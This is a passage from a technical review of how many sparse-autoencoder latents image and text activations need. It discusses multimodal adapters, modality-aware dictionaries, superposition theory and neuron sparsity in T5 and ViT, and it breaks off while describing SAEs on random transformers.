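Now double the vector's length. The thresholds stay where they were, so a latent needs an overlap of only 1.5 times the typical size, and about 6.7% of latents exceed it:

$$16{,}384 \times 0.0668 \approx 1{,}095$$

The second vector means no more than the first but activates fifty times as many latents. Real latents don't point in random directions, so these numbers are only illustrative. But if the adapter produces larger activations than text does, more latents will activate even when images contain no additional features. The squared error will also rise, because Venhoff and colleagues didn't divide it by the variance of the activations.

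The later layers are more informative because the dictionary fits image tokens better there. From about layer 18, image tokens activated roughly as many latents as text tokens, with a similar error. This is evidence against the idea that image tokens need several times as many latents wherever they occur. However, it applies only to the information a frozen language model still carries at that depth. Fine visual detail that does not help answer questions may have been lost earlier, in the adapter or the first layers.

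### Changing only the adapter

If a poor fit causes the high counts, a better adapter should lower them for the same pictures. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to produce activations that fit a language model's features. They froze the language models and the three image encoders, which had been trained differently: CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and I-JEPA learned to predict its own representation of hidden parts of a picture.

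The loss for the adapter had two terms. One rewarded correct answers about the picture, and the other penalized the error of a text SAE in reconstructing the image tokens at the first five layers of the language model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$$

Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B when they left out the second term. When they included it, image tokens matched text tokens from the first layer, both in error and in the fraction of latents that were active. Neither term penalizes the number of active latents, so that number fell as a by-product of the better fit.

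The number of active latents at image positions also depends on which language model receives the image. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, image tokens from an ordinary adapter had a high active fraction at every depth and never converged with text, though the extra loss term corrected this as well. Late convergence is therefore not a general property of multimodal models.

An adapter could reduce the squared error partly by making image activations smaller, which would also push more scores below the thresholds. But this can't be the whole explanation. Shrinking an activation leaves the ranking of its latents roughly unchanged, yet with DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the share of pictures for which one of the three strongest latents matched the content roughly tripled on average. Interventions also improved. When Kravets and colleagues added a latent's direction to the patches showing an object, to make the model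 describe a different object there, the average score rose from 0.06 to 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Making the description sparser might also have removed information about the picture. Results on GQA, a set of questions about images, suggest that this depends on which networks are combined. With DINOv2 and LLaMA, accuracy rose from 41.0% with the ordinary adapter to 51.6% with the sparser one, so the ordinary adapter's extra active latents were evidently not needed to answer the questions. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 42.1%. It fell further with CLIP and Gemma 2 9B, from 49.6% to 44.2%, and there the constraint may have removed useful visual information.

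### The counts for CLIP, I-JEPA and DINOv2

Kravets and colleagues also report average counts of about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2, all with Gemma 2 2B. These are counts of image tokens, so they don't measure L0, the number of latents active on each token. For each picture, the researchers identified the tokens with the strongest activations at each layer and counted how many different tokens appeared across the layers. A count of 5 means the strongest activations in a picture came from about five of its 256 tokens.

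They interpret the higher counts for I-JEPA and DINOv2 as a sign that these encoders activate more concepts per image. That doesn't follow, because several concepts can have their strongest activation on the same token. The difference may instead reflect where each encoder stores information. When a latent matched an object in the picture, the token where it was most active lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. This fits Ro and colleagues' finding that some CLIP patches carry information about the whole scene. If most concepts have their strongest activation on a few such patches, CLIP will have a low count however many concepts it represents.

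### Dictionaries trained on image tokens

Training an SAE on the image tokens themselves is another way to separate poor fit from a larger number of features. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* for LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B further trained on images. They took text SAEs with about 32,000 latents and continued training them on 50,000 image-question pairs. One version was trained only on image tokens, one only on text tokens and one on both. All used TopK with $k = 50$.

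The dictionaries trained on image tokens moved away from the original text dictionary in the early layers but stayed closer to it in the deeper ones, while those trained on text tokens stayed close throughout. This supports the explanation that image tokens fit a text dictionary badly in early layers because they are represented by different directions there.

Even with their own dictionary, image tokens were harder to reconstruct than text tokens. The image SAEs improved more slowly and levelled off with more of the variance unexplained, even though they had more training tokens. Larger image activations can't explain this gap, because the measure is relative to the variance of the activations. At face value, image tokens in this model would need more than 50 active latents to reach the accuracy that text tokens reach with 50.

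This is less certain because the starting dictionary came from text, which gave the text SAEs an advantage that 50,000 pictures may not have been enough to overcome. The text also consisted of questions about pictures, which tend to be short and similar to one another, so 50 latents may describe them unusually well. Ordinary prose would be a harder test for the text SAEs.

The result also differs from that of Choi and colleagues, whose TopK SAEs explained at least as much variance in image models as in language models at equal L0. Their image activations came from networks built for images, while the image activations here had passed through an adapter into a language model. The two results suggest that how well 50 latents describe an image token depends heavily on the network processing it.

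Batra and colleagues also checked whether a second training run would produce the same dictionary, using another multimodal model, PaliGemma 2. The directions of corresponding latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. But both runs started from the same text SAE, which makes agreement much more likely, and they tested only one target L0, 50. Repeating the check from random initializations, with separate image and text SAEs at several target L0s, would show which L0 gives the most stable dictionary for each modality.

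### One value of k for pictures and captions

CLIP has a different kind of shared space, which holds one final vector, or embedding, for each whole picture or caption. An SAE for these embeddings therefore has one L0 per picture or caption, which isn't comparable with L0 values for individual patches or words.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, tested whether a concept has the same direction in image and text embeddings. They trained separate SAEs on pictures and captions, then paired latents that tended to be active on matching pictures and captions. The average cosine distance between paired directions, where 0 means identical, was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for pairs from two SAEs trained on the same modality. Part of this difference comes from latents that weren't reproducible. When both latents in a pair were among the most stable 5%, the distance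 fell to about 0.27, which is still larger than the distance within one modality.

If a model represents the same concept in different directions for pictures and captions, a shared SAE can use a separate latent for each. This requires a larger dictionary but not a higher L0, since a picture activates only the picture version of each latent. Splitting a concept this way also lowers feature density. If half the inputs are pictures, a latent that responds to dogs only in pictures is active on about half as many inputs as one that responds to dogs in both pictures and captions.

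Forcing both versions into one latent has a cost in accuracy. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two directions. The best compromise lies halfway between them, and it misses the following share of each feature's squared strength:

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

At the average distance of 0.56, $\rho$ is 0.44 and the loss is 28%. For the most stable pairs, the loss is about 14%. The SAE can recover the missing part only by activating other latents, so a dictionary that merges image and text features may need a higher L0 than one that keeps them separate.

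Lee and colleagues then compared different values of $k$, using the same $k$ for pictures and captions. They trained the SAEs on 2.8 million pairs and tested whether a picture's latents could be used to identify its caption. Recall is the percentage of pictures for which the correct caption ranked first. The table covers three designs with the same total number of parameters. The "merged" SAE has an extra penalty, a group-sparse loss, that encourages pictures and captions to share latents. For the "matched" design, Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs and paired their latents.

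| SAE design | Recall, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | Squared error, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 3.0% | 6.1% | 9.8% | 0.131 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| Merged | 5.1% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.091 |
| Matched | 13.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.062 |

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that 32 is the best $k$ for retrieval holds only for their own matched SAE design. The other two designs did best at 64, the highest value tested, and might have done even better at higher values. The best $k$ therefore changed with the SAE design even though the embeddings stayed the same.

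Merging can make an SAE much less accurate. The merged SAE with $k = 64$ was only about as accurate as the shared SAE with $k = 32$, though some of this gap may come from the penalty itself, which also discourages strong activations. The shared SAE avoided most of this loss by keeping many concepts separate. The same latent best identified a category in both pictures and captions for only 16 of 65 everyday categories, compared with 29 pairs in the matched design.

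Retrieval is also an indirect test of L0. The score depends on latents that correspond across modalities, so a latent for a purely visual detail may lower it even if the detail is a real feature of the picture. This could explain why the matched design's retrieval got worse at $k = 64$ while its reconstruction kept improving. The matching method had a larger effect than $k$. In a single run at $k = 32$, replacing one-to-one pairs with a more flexible alignment raised recall from 18.7% to 25.5%. So the peak at 32 doesn't show that a picture has about 32 features, or that a picture and a caption have equally many.

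### A separate k for each modality

*Modality-aware* SAEs come closest to setting separate limits on active latents for images and text. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) divided the dictionary into one part for image tokens, one for text tokens and one for both. They trained the SAEs on the middle layer of three multimodal language models. Each image token activates up to 27 latents from the image part and up to 37 from the shared part. The same limits apply to text tokens, which use the text part instead of the image part, so $k$ is 64 for both.

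The number of latents a token can activate in each part depends on the part's size. In the SAE for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image and text parts have 6,144 latents each and the common part has 8,192. A token can activate about 0.4% of the latents in its own part and about 0.5% of those in the common part. The equal budgets for images and text come from the symmetrical design, not from a search for the best $k$ in each modality.

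Dividing the dictionary improved the latents without raising L0. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a score for the similarity of the image inputs that activate a latent rose from 0.47 with an ordinary SAE to 0.65, and the corresponding text score rose from 0.62 to 0.70. The new scores cover only the common part of the dictionary, while those for the ordinary SAE cover all its latents, but Liang and colleagues report that their design also did better in a comparison with matched budgets. Joseph and colleagues had suspected that $k = 64$ was too low for images because some latents responded to unrelated things. These results suggest that the structure of the dictionary can cause part of that problem, so incoherent image latents aren't enough reason to raise $k$.

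None of these studies set a different $k$ for images and text. With a threshold, as in the Gemma SAEs, the number of active latents can differ between the two, but it depends on how well the dictionary fits. Lee and colleagues also tried BatchTopK, which in a shared SAE would allot more of the budget to images than to text, or the reverse, if that improved the fit, but the paper gives no separate counts. With the modality-aware design, one could easily test this directly by keeping the text budget at 64 and varying the number of latents available to image tokens until both modalities reach the same explained variance.

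## Sparsity as a property of the data

One explanation for a higher L0 in image models is that images are denser data than text, meaning that a patch of an image has more properties on average than a piece of a word. This average is the sum of the properties' densities, just as L0 is the sum of the latents' densities. If this is right, a faithful description of the patch needs more active latents, whichever network and SAE produce it.

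The sum could be larger because patches have more possible properties or because each property is more common, and these two cases have different consequences for superposition. The sum also depends on how finely one divides the properties. If ten properties always occur together, counting them separately adds ten times as much as counting them as one, although both descriptions convey the same information. The claim is therefore best understood as about independent properties, which don't predict one another. It also assumes a fixed unit of input, since a larger patch can contain more properties.

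### Sparse coding of natural images and sounds

The idea that natural data have sparse descriptions is older than SAEs. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, described small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimized

$$\sum_{x}\Big[I(x)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $I(x)$ is the brightness at pixel $x$, $\phi_i$ is a pattern and $a_i$ is its strength in the patch. The penalty $S$ is low when most strengths are close to zero. An SAE's loss has the same two parts, but Olshausen and Field had no encoder and instead searched for the best strengths for each patch.

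The patterns that emerged were short edges and bars, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells, which are neurons in the first part of the cortex to process vision, respond to similar patterns. Since the objective contains nothing about edges, they must have come from the photographs and the pressure to be sparse.

Smith and Lewicki (2006) did something similar for sound in *Efficient auditory coding*. They described a waveform as a sum of short sound shapes, each able to start at any moment. They alternated between finding a description that used few shapes and adjusting the shapes to make such descriptions more accurate. Most of the shapes learned from animal calls and environmental sounds were oscillations at one frequency that rose quickly and faded slowly, much like the responses of fibres in a cat's auditory nerve.

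These studies show that natural images and natural sounds both allow sparse descriptions, but not that they share one best level of sparsity. In the image study, the number of active patterns depends on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. In the sound study, the number of shapes per second rises with the accuracy required. The two counts also can't be compared directly, because one is per image patch and the other is per second.

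Both studies also describe raw signals, whereas an SAE describes a network's activations. A network may discard much of the signal and add information from the context. The difference is extreme in text, where a raw token is one entry from a fixed vocabulary, so its simplest description has an L0 of 1. Any higher L0 in a language model reflects information the network has computed about the token and its context.

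### How rarity leads to superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied the link between feature density and superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list of features $x$ into fewer numbers with a matrix $W$, then tries to restore it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

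In one example, a network has two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Without a ReLU, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however rare they are.

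With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of features per dimension also rose as features became rarer, but it stayed at two over a wide range of densities, where the features again formed opposite pairs.

The earlier example from Shi and colleagues, in which two features of density $p$ share a single number, also shows when sharing is worthwhile. A network could instead store only the first feature and always treat the second as absent, for an average squared error of $p$. Sharing misses both features when they occur together, so its average error is $2p^2$. It is better when

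$$2p^2 < p, \quad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a density of 1%, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. At 40%, it cuts the error only from 0.4 to 0.32.

The exact threshold depends on how the network decodes the number. Shi and colleagues note that storing only one feature works better if the network estimates the other as its average instead of zero. The error then drops to $p(1-p)$, and sharing the number is better only when $p$ is below one third.

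### What denser image features would predict

If image features are denser than text features, image networks should store fewer features per dimension. The effect on L0 is less obvious, because making each feature ten times as common would raise L0 tenfold if the number of features stayed the same, but a network of fixed width may be unable to store as many denser features.

Elhage and colleagues estimate this limit using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To store $n$ features of density $p$, a network needs a number of dimensions $m$ of at least

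$$m \ge C\,n\,p\,\log\frac{1}{p}$$

where $C$ is a constant. They caution that the result doesn't carry over to their networks in a completely straightforward way. Since L0 is $n \times p$, rearranging gives a limit on L0:

$$L_0 \le \frac{m}{C\,\log(1/p)}$$

Suppose a text network with a feature density of 0.1% and an image network with a density of 1% have the same width and are both at this limit. The image network then stores 6.7 times fewer features, but its L0, the number active at once, is only 1.5 times as high. For its L0 to be ten times the text network's, its features would have to be present on about half of all inputs. At such densities the formula is no longer reliable, and superposition has little or no benefit.

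Denser image features could therefore explain a modest gap between networks of equal width, such as CLIP and GPT-2 Small, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain this way. The gap could be larger if the text network were far below its limit.

The prediction about superposition is harder to check, because most of the evidence concerns neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because later features are rarer. For example, fewer pictures contain a floppy ear than an edge. They find that first-layer neurons in language models are often extremely polysemantic. This layer may have to separate rare meanings of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German.

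Both observations fit the idea that rare features lead to superposition. However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and neither observation gives a number of features per dimension to compare between images and text.

Shi and colleagues list studies of superposition and feature recovery in vision, brain recordings, single cells and other fields, but warn that the results aren't comparable. In one of these studies, of a transformer that forecasts time series, widening the dictionary changed performance by only 0.2% on average, and much of the dictionary stayed inactive. The author concluded that this model didn't need superposition to forecast competitively. The need for superposition may therefore depend on the kind of data, though this result comes from one model.

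### Correlated features

The calculations so far treat features as independent, but many real features tend to occur together or exclude one another. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together took separate dimensions when there was room. With less room they lay side by side, and with still less they merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, since they couldn't cancel each other out.

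Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic correlations in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained a small network to compress and reconstruct each list. Because the words themselves are the features, the researchers knew exactly which features were present.

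Interference sometimes helped the network reconstruct words. The network placed "Christmas" near the winter months, so "December" strengthened the reconstruction of "Christmas" when both words were present. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative constant kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for similar passages that didn't contain it.

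This kind of sharing was most common when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. The penalty matters because giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000, while capturing only the main patterns of co-occurrence in 800 dimensions requires about 800.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words fairly well, even though their directions overlapped. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder. Common features can therefore share dimensions too, if they are correlated. If image features were denser than text features but also more strongly correlated, an image network might have as much superposition as a text network. Prieto and colleagues used only text, so they didn't test this.

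Correlation between properties can also reduce the number of latents a good description needs, because one latent can stand for properties that nearly always occur together, as in the earlier description-length example. A patch of dog fur may have a dozen visible properties and still need few latents.

### Common and rare features

A related idea is that text features follow a power law, with a few very common features and many rare ones, while image features don't. Elhage and colleagues assume that features are sparse in both, since most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. They left open how to estimate the densities of features in real networks.

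For text, Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the densities of latents in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. He ranked the latents from most to least common and fitted a Zipf curve, a type of power law:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here $i$ is a latent's rank and $p_i$ is its density. For activations of the size used in GPT-2 Small, $\alpha$ was about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. The curve fitted well overall ($R^2$ = 0.982) and even better between ranks 100 and 20,000 ($R^2$ = 0.996). The rarest latents deviated noticeably from the curve.

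If a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 32 followed such a curve exactly, its most common latent would be active on 49% of tokens, the 100th most common on 3.6% and the 10,000th on 0.04%. The 1,000 most common latents would account for about 59% of all activity. Extending the curve to twice as many latents would raise L0 by only 8%.

L0 therefore depends mainly on the common features. A long tail of rare names and topics gives a language model many features to store in superposition, but adds little to the number active on each token. Frequency curves of different shapes can also have the same sum, so text and images could have equal L0 even if feature frequencies followed a power law only in text.

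The densities of latents may differ from those of the network's own features. Ayonrinde suggests that rare latents get fewer updates during training and so become rarer still. A power law is still plausible for text, because word frequencies follow one.

His measurements cover only language models, so they support only the first half of the claim. Testing the second half would require fitting the same curve to an image SAE, and the result would depend on which images were used. ImageNet, for example, has roughly equal numbers of photographs in each of its 1,000 categories. Features specific to those categories would be about equally common, so a flatter curve could reflect how people assembled the dataset.

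### SAEs that vary the number of active latents

If L0 depends on content, complex inputs should need more active latents than simple ones, even within one kind of data. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, built an SAE on this assumption. They had GPT-4.1-mini score the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear model to predict each passage's score from the activation at its last token in the language model being studied. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72 for Pythia-70M and up to 0.81 for Gemma 2 2B.

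These correlations show that language models represent something like the complexity of a passage, but they don't show that complex passages need more latents, because a preset formula converts the complexity score into $k$. For one physics passage, the formula allowed 298 latents, but only 242 had positive scores and could be active.

The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B when Yao and colleagues changed how steeply $k$ rises with complexity, and when they raised the upper limit on $k$.

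| Setting | Lowest k | Highest k | Average k | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle slope, limit of 320 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| Default slope, limit of 320 | 96 | 291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| Steep slope, limit of 320 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 74.2% |
| Default slope, limit of 640 | 170 | 579 | 415 | 78.9% |

With the limit at 320, the most complex passages got between 1.6 and 5.4 times as many latents as the simplest, yet explained variance hardly changed. So these results don't show how much the number of latents should vary. Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction than TopK at equal sparsity, but they trained all the SAEs on only 250,000 activations, which is very few for 16,384 latents.

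*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) lets the SAE learn how many latents to use for each input. A small network predicts this number, and training adjusts the prediction to improve the reconstruction. A penalty keeps the average close to a target set by the researchers, and no input can get more than twice the target. The method can thus show which inputs get more latents than others, but not how many an average image or token needs.

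The developers of SoftSAE trained it on Gemma 2 2B and on CLIP, using one vector for each whole picture. It used few latents for pictures of a single object on a plain background, often a bird. It used many for pictures with several objects or with writing, and for texts that require more background knowledge. The developers conclude that the number of latents correlates closely with complexity, but they base this on examples and give no correlation coefficient.

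They also simplified complex pictures to see whether the number fell. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered it, but blurring those parts or filling them in to match the background lowered it more. The sharp edges of the rectangles apparently counted as extra content, so the number reflects visual contrast as well as meaning.

Letting the number of active latents vary between inputs did little to increase the variance explained. On CLIP, SoftSAE explained 90.6% of the variance with an average of 104 active latents, compared with 90.4% for TopK with 100. On Gemma, SoftSAE explained 87.4% with an average of 74, while TopK explained 88.2% with 80. BatchTopK, which also lets the number vary, explained 88.2% with an average of 76. If inputs differed greatly in how many latents they need, a flexible SAE should have a clearer advantage over one that gives every input the same number. However,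 the lack of a clear advantage may also be because the learned allocation is far from the best one.

### Variation within and between modalities

The same experiments allow a rough comparison between images and text. A TopK SAE needed 100 active latents to explain 90.4% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, and 160 to explain the same share in Gemma's token activations. Relative to vector width, however, the images needed more latents, about 20% of CLIP's 512 dimensions compared with about 7% of Gemma's 2,304. The dictionaries also differed in size, and a whole image isn't equivalent to a single token, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind of data is denser.

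Within text, AdaptiveK's default setting gives the most complex passages three times as many latents as the simplest, and BatchTopK can assign anywhere from 1 to more than 80 latents to a single token. This variation is at least as large as the roughly twofold difference Choi and colleagues found between images and text when they trained SAEs the same way on both. It is mostly smaller than the 6- to 35-fold gap between the first SAEs for CLIP and GPT-2, but differences in penalty and accuracy probably account for much of that gap.

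A wide spread within each modality makes its average depend on the sample, though the averages could still differ between modalities. Photographs of birds against the sky and photographs of crowded shops could have different best values of L0, as could children's stories and physics papers. The best L0 for the same pictures may also depend on the network. For example, SoftSAE's high counts for pictures with writing may reflect CLIP's training on captions as much as the pictures.

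## Sparsity as a property of architecture and training

A rival explanation is that networks become sparse because of how engineers build and train them, and would do so on other data too. The gap in L0 between image and text models would then come from their different architectures, objectives and training settings, and it should shrink if researchers trained the same kind of network on images and on text. This explanation requires that training produce sparsity even on data without structure, and that changes in architecture or training alter the number of active units by as much as the gap.

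### Active neurons in trained transformers

Most of the evidence concerns neurons, which researchers can count without an SAE. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every token separately. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by one matrix, applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix:

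$$a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each $a_i$ is the output of one hidden neuron. With a ReLU, the neuron is active only when $k_i \cdot x$ is positive.

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) counted active neurons in T5-Base, a language model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and in the image classifier ViT-B/16. Both have 3,072 hidden neurons per layer. Before training, about half the neurons were active on a given token, as expected with random weights. After training, the average was 3.0% in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, or about 92 and 194 neurons. The training objective did not reward sparsity, and dead neurons did not cause it. In the first layer of T5-Base, 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens, but every neuron was active on some.

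The image model therefore had about twice as many active neurons as the text model. But the two networks also differed in task and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), so this comparison can't show that images caused the difference.

### Random labels, random images and unlimited data

Li and colleagues then used ViT to test three explanations based on the data. They trained it on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 categories.

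The network stayed sparse when trained on random labels, which suggests that its sparsity doesn't come from meaningful labels. The share of active neurons fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%. With every label random, the first five layers became sparser than usual and the other seven became denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active.

They then replaced each picture with random pixels, which have no edges, objects or other regularities. The first four layers became sparser and the last few became denser. Again, no layer reached 10%.

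The third possibility was that the network had more capacity than it needed to memorize its training set. To test this, they generated new random pictures with random labels throughout training, so the network never saw the same pair twice. The first four layers were again sparser than usual, but about 10% to 20% of neurons were active in layers 4 to 7 (counting from 0).

Li and colleagues conclude that labels, images and spare capacity all affect the number of active neurons, but that none fully explains sparsity, because the share of active neurons in every layer ended far below the initial 50%. They tentatively attribute the sparsity to the way training changes the weights.

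The controls show that an image classifier can become sparse without natural images, but data could still contribute to the twofold gap between T5 and ViT. With unlimited random data, the share of nonzero activations in the middle layers was roughly 1.6 to 3.2 times ViT's usual average of 6.3%, so changing the data can have an effect as large as that gap. There was also no matching control for text, such as training T5 on random token sequences.

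### Why training turns neurons off

At the start of training, the output weights $v_i$ are random, so an active neuron's contribution has nothing to do with the right answer and on average adds to the error. Li and colleagues prove this for the last MLP in a network. With half the squared error as the loss $\ell$, and with $p_i = k_i \cdot x$ as the neuron's input, the expected slope for an active neuron is

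$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v_i\|^2 > 0$$

Training moves against the slope, so it lowers $p_i$, and once $p_i$ falls below zero, the ReLU turns the neuron off. This argument applies to any kind of data, but only at the very start of training, because the output weights soon come to depend on the data.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, look for an explanation of activation sparsity that covers all of training. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is low and small changes to the weights barely raise it. Standard training tends to end in flat minima because its random fluctuations push the weights out of narrow ones.

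The link to sparsity comes from the gradient, the list of slopes that training follows. With a ReLU, an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the gradient of the first matrix. The total squared gradient is therefore the number of active neurons multiplied by the average contribution of each one. For the standard classification loss, the total also equals a measure of how sharp the minimum is, which gives

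$$\text{active neurons} = \frac{\text{sharpness}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x\|^2\left(\partial \ell/\partial a_i\right)^2 \,\middle|\, a_i > 0\right]}$$

At a given denominator, a flatter minimum must have fewer active neurons.

Peng and colleagues measured the numerator and denominator of the fraction in ViT during training. The sharpness measure in the numerator rose, but the denominator rose faster, so the number of active neurons fell. This counts against the idea that networks become sparse by becoming flatter, since ViT was becoming sharper by this measure. The equation holds throughout training, so we can't tell from it which quantity drives the others. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the quantities change as they do.

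### Architecture and training settings

Li and colleagues found that deeper networks are sparser. In a version of T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while shallower versions had more than 1% active in every layer.

Widening the MLP lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number. A wide network can therefore look sparser than a narrow one by percentage but denser by count, which is the measure to compare with L0.

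Sparsity also depends on the type of network. ResNets, an older design that slides small filters across images, had more than 10% of their neurons active in every layer after training on ImageNet-1k, the smaller, 1,000-category version of ImageNet, while ViT averaged 5.7% on the same dataset. A language model with tanh, an activation function that isn't flat at zero, did not become sparse at all.

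Peng and colleagues trained both vision and language transformers, using ReLU in the standard versions. The table compares their results with those of Li and colleagues for networks with 3,072 neurons per layer.

| Study | Network | Training data | Share active | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base | C4 (web text) | 3.0% | 92 |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 6.3% | 194 |
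| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 5.7% | 174 |
| Peng and colleagues | T5-Base | Part of C4 | 29.9% | 919 |
| Peng and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 8.7% | 267 |
| Peng and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Part of LAION (captioned pictures) | 9.2% | 283 |

In the first study, the image model had twice as many active neurons as the text model, but in the second, the text model had more than three times as many as the image models.

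The two T5 results differ by a factor of ten, although both networks had the same design and trained on C4 for 100,000 steps with batches of 256. Li and colleagues used the Adafactor optimizer and switched off a random 10% of units during training (dropout). Peng and colleagues used AdamW without dropout and prepared the text differently. Their T5 may also have learned poorly. Its test loss was 4.88, and if that is the usual average per token, the model typically gave the correct token a probability below 1%. The result is therefore weak evidence about text models in general, but it does show how much training can change the count within one modality.

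By contrast, changing both the pictures and the training objective had little effect on ViT. It had 8.7% of its neurons active after learning to classify ImageNet and 9.2% after learning to match LAION pictures with captions. Swin Transformer, a different image architecture with twice as many MLPs, had 5.7% active on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues conclude that sparsity in unmodified vision models depends mainly on architecture and size.

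They also changed the activation function, the normalization and the inputs to the MLPs to encourage sparsity. The share of active neurons in ViT then fell to 5.5% on ImageNet but only to 7.5% on LAION. They suggest that the changes remove redundant activity, so the difficulty of the data matters more. That would mean the data has some effect on sparsity, but each network was trained only once, so the difference may be partly chance.

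Restricting the number of active neurons gives a better idea of how many a network needs. Li and colleagues trained versions of both networks that keep only the $k$ strongest neurons in each MLP. With 64, T5 performed about as well as the ordinary version. ViT needed 256 on ImageNet-21k but lost almost no accuracy with 128 on ImageNet-1k. In a separate test on ImageNet-1k, a penalty on neuron activity reduced the average share of active neurons to 3.3%, or about 103 neurons, and accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.6%. ViT can therefore be nearly as sparse as Li and colleagues' T5, with little loss of accuracy, when the task is easy enough.

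### From neurons to L0

These counts set an upper limit on the useful L0 of an SAE trained on MLP outputs. An MLP's output, like an SAE's reconstruction, is a sum of directions $v_i$ with positive strengths. The neurons of T5-Base therefore already describe that output perfectly, using a dictionary of 3,072 entries with an average of 92 active, and those of ViT-B/16 do so with 194 active. An SAE that needed more active latents for the same output would be less economical than the network itself. The counts are not themselves values of L0, because a neuron may respond to several features and a feature may involve several neurons.

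However, this limit doesn't apply to most of the SAEs compared so far, because they describe the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many MLPs and attention layers. Two networks could have equally sparse neurons in every layer and still need different L0 values for their residual streams.

Many current language models have no exact count of active neurons because they use the activation functions SiLU or GELU, which produce many values near zero but almost none at zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "critical sparsity", the largest share of these values that a model can lose, smallest first, while keeping at least 99% of its original performance. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, but it also varied substantially between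 tasks. The number of neurons that count as active thus depends on the required accuracy, as L0 often does.

### SAEs on random transformers

An SAE can also be tested on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and others randomized them too. As a further control, they kept the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared.

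They used TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in passages of text.

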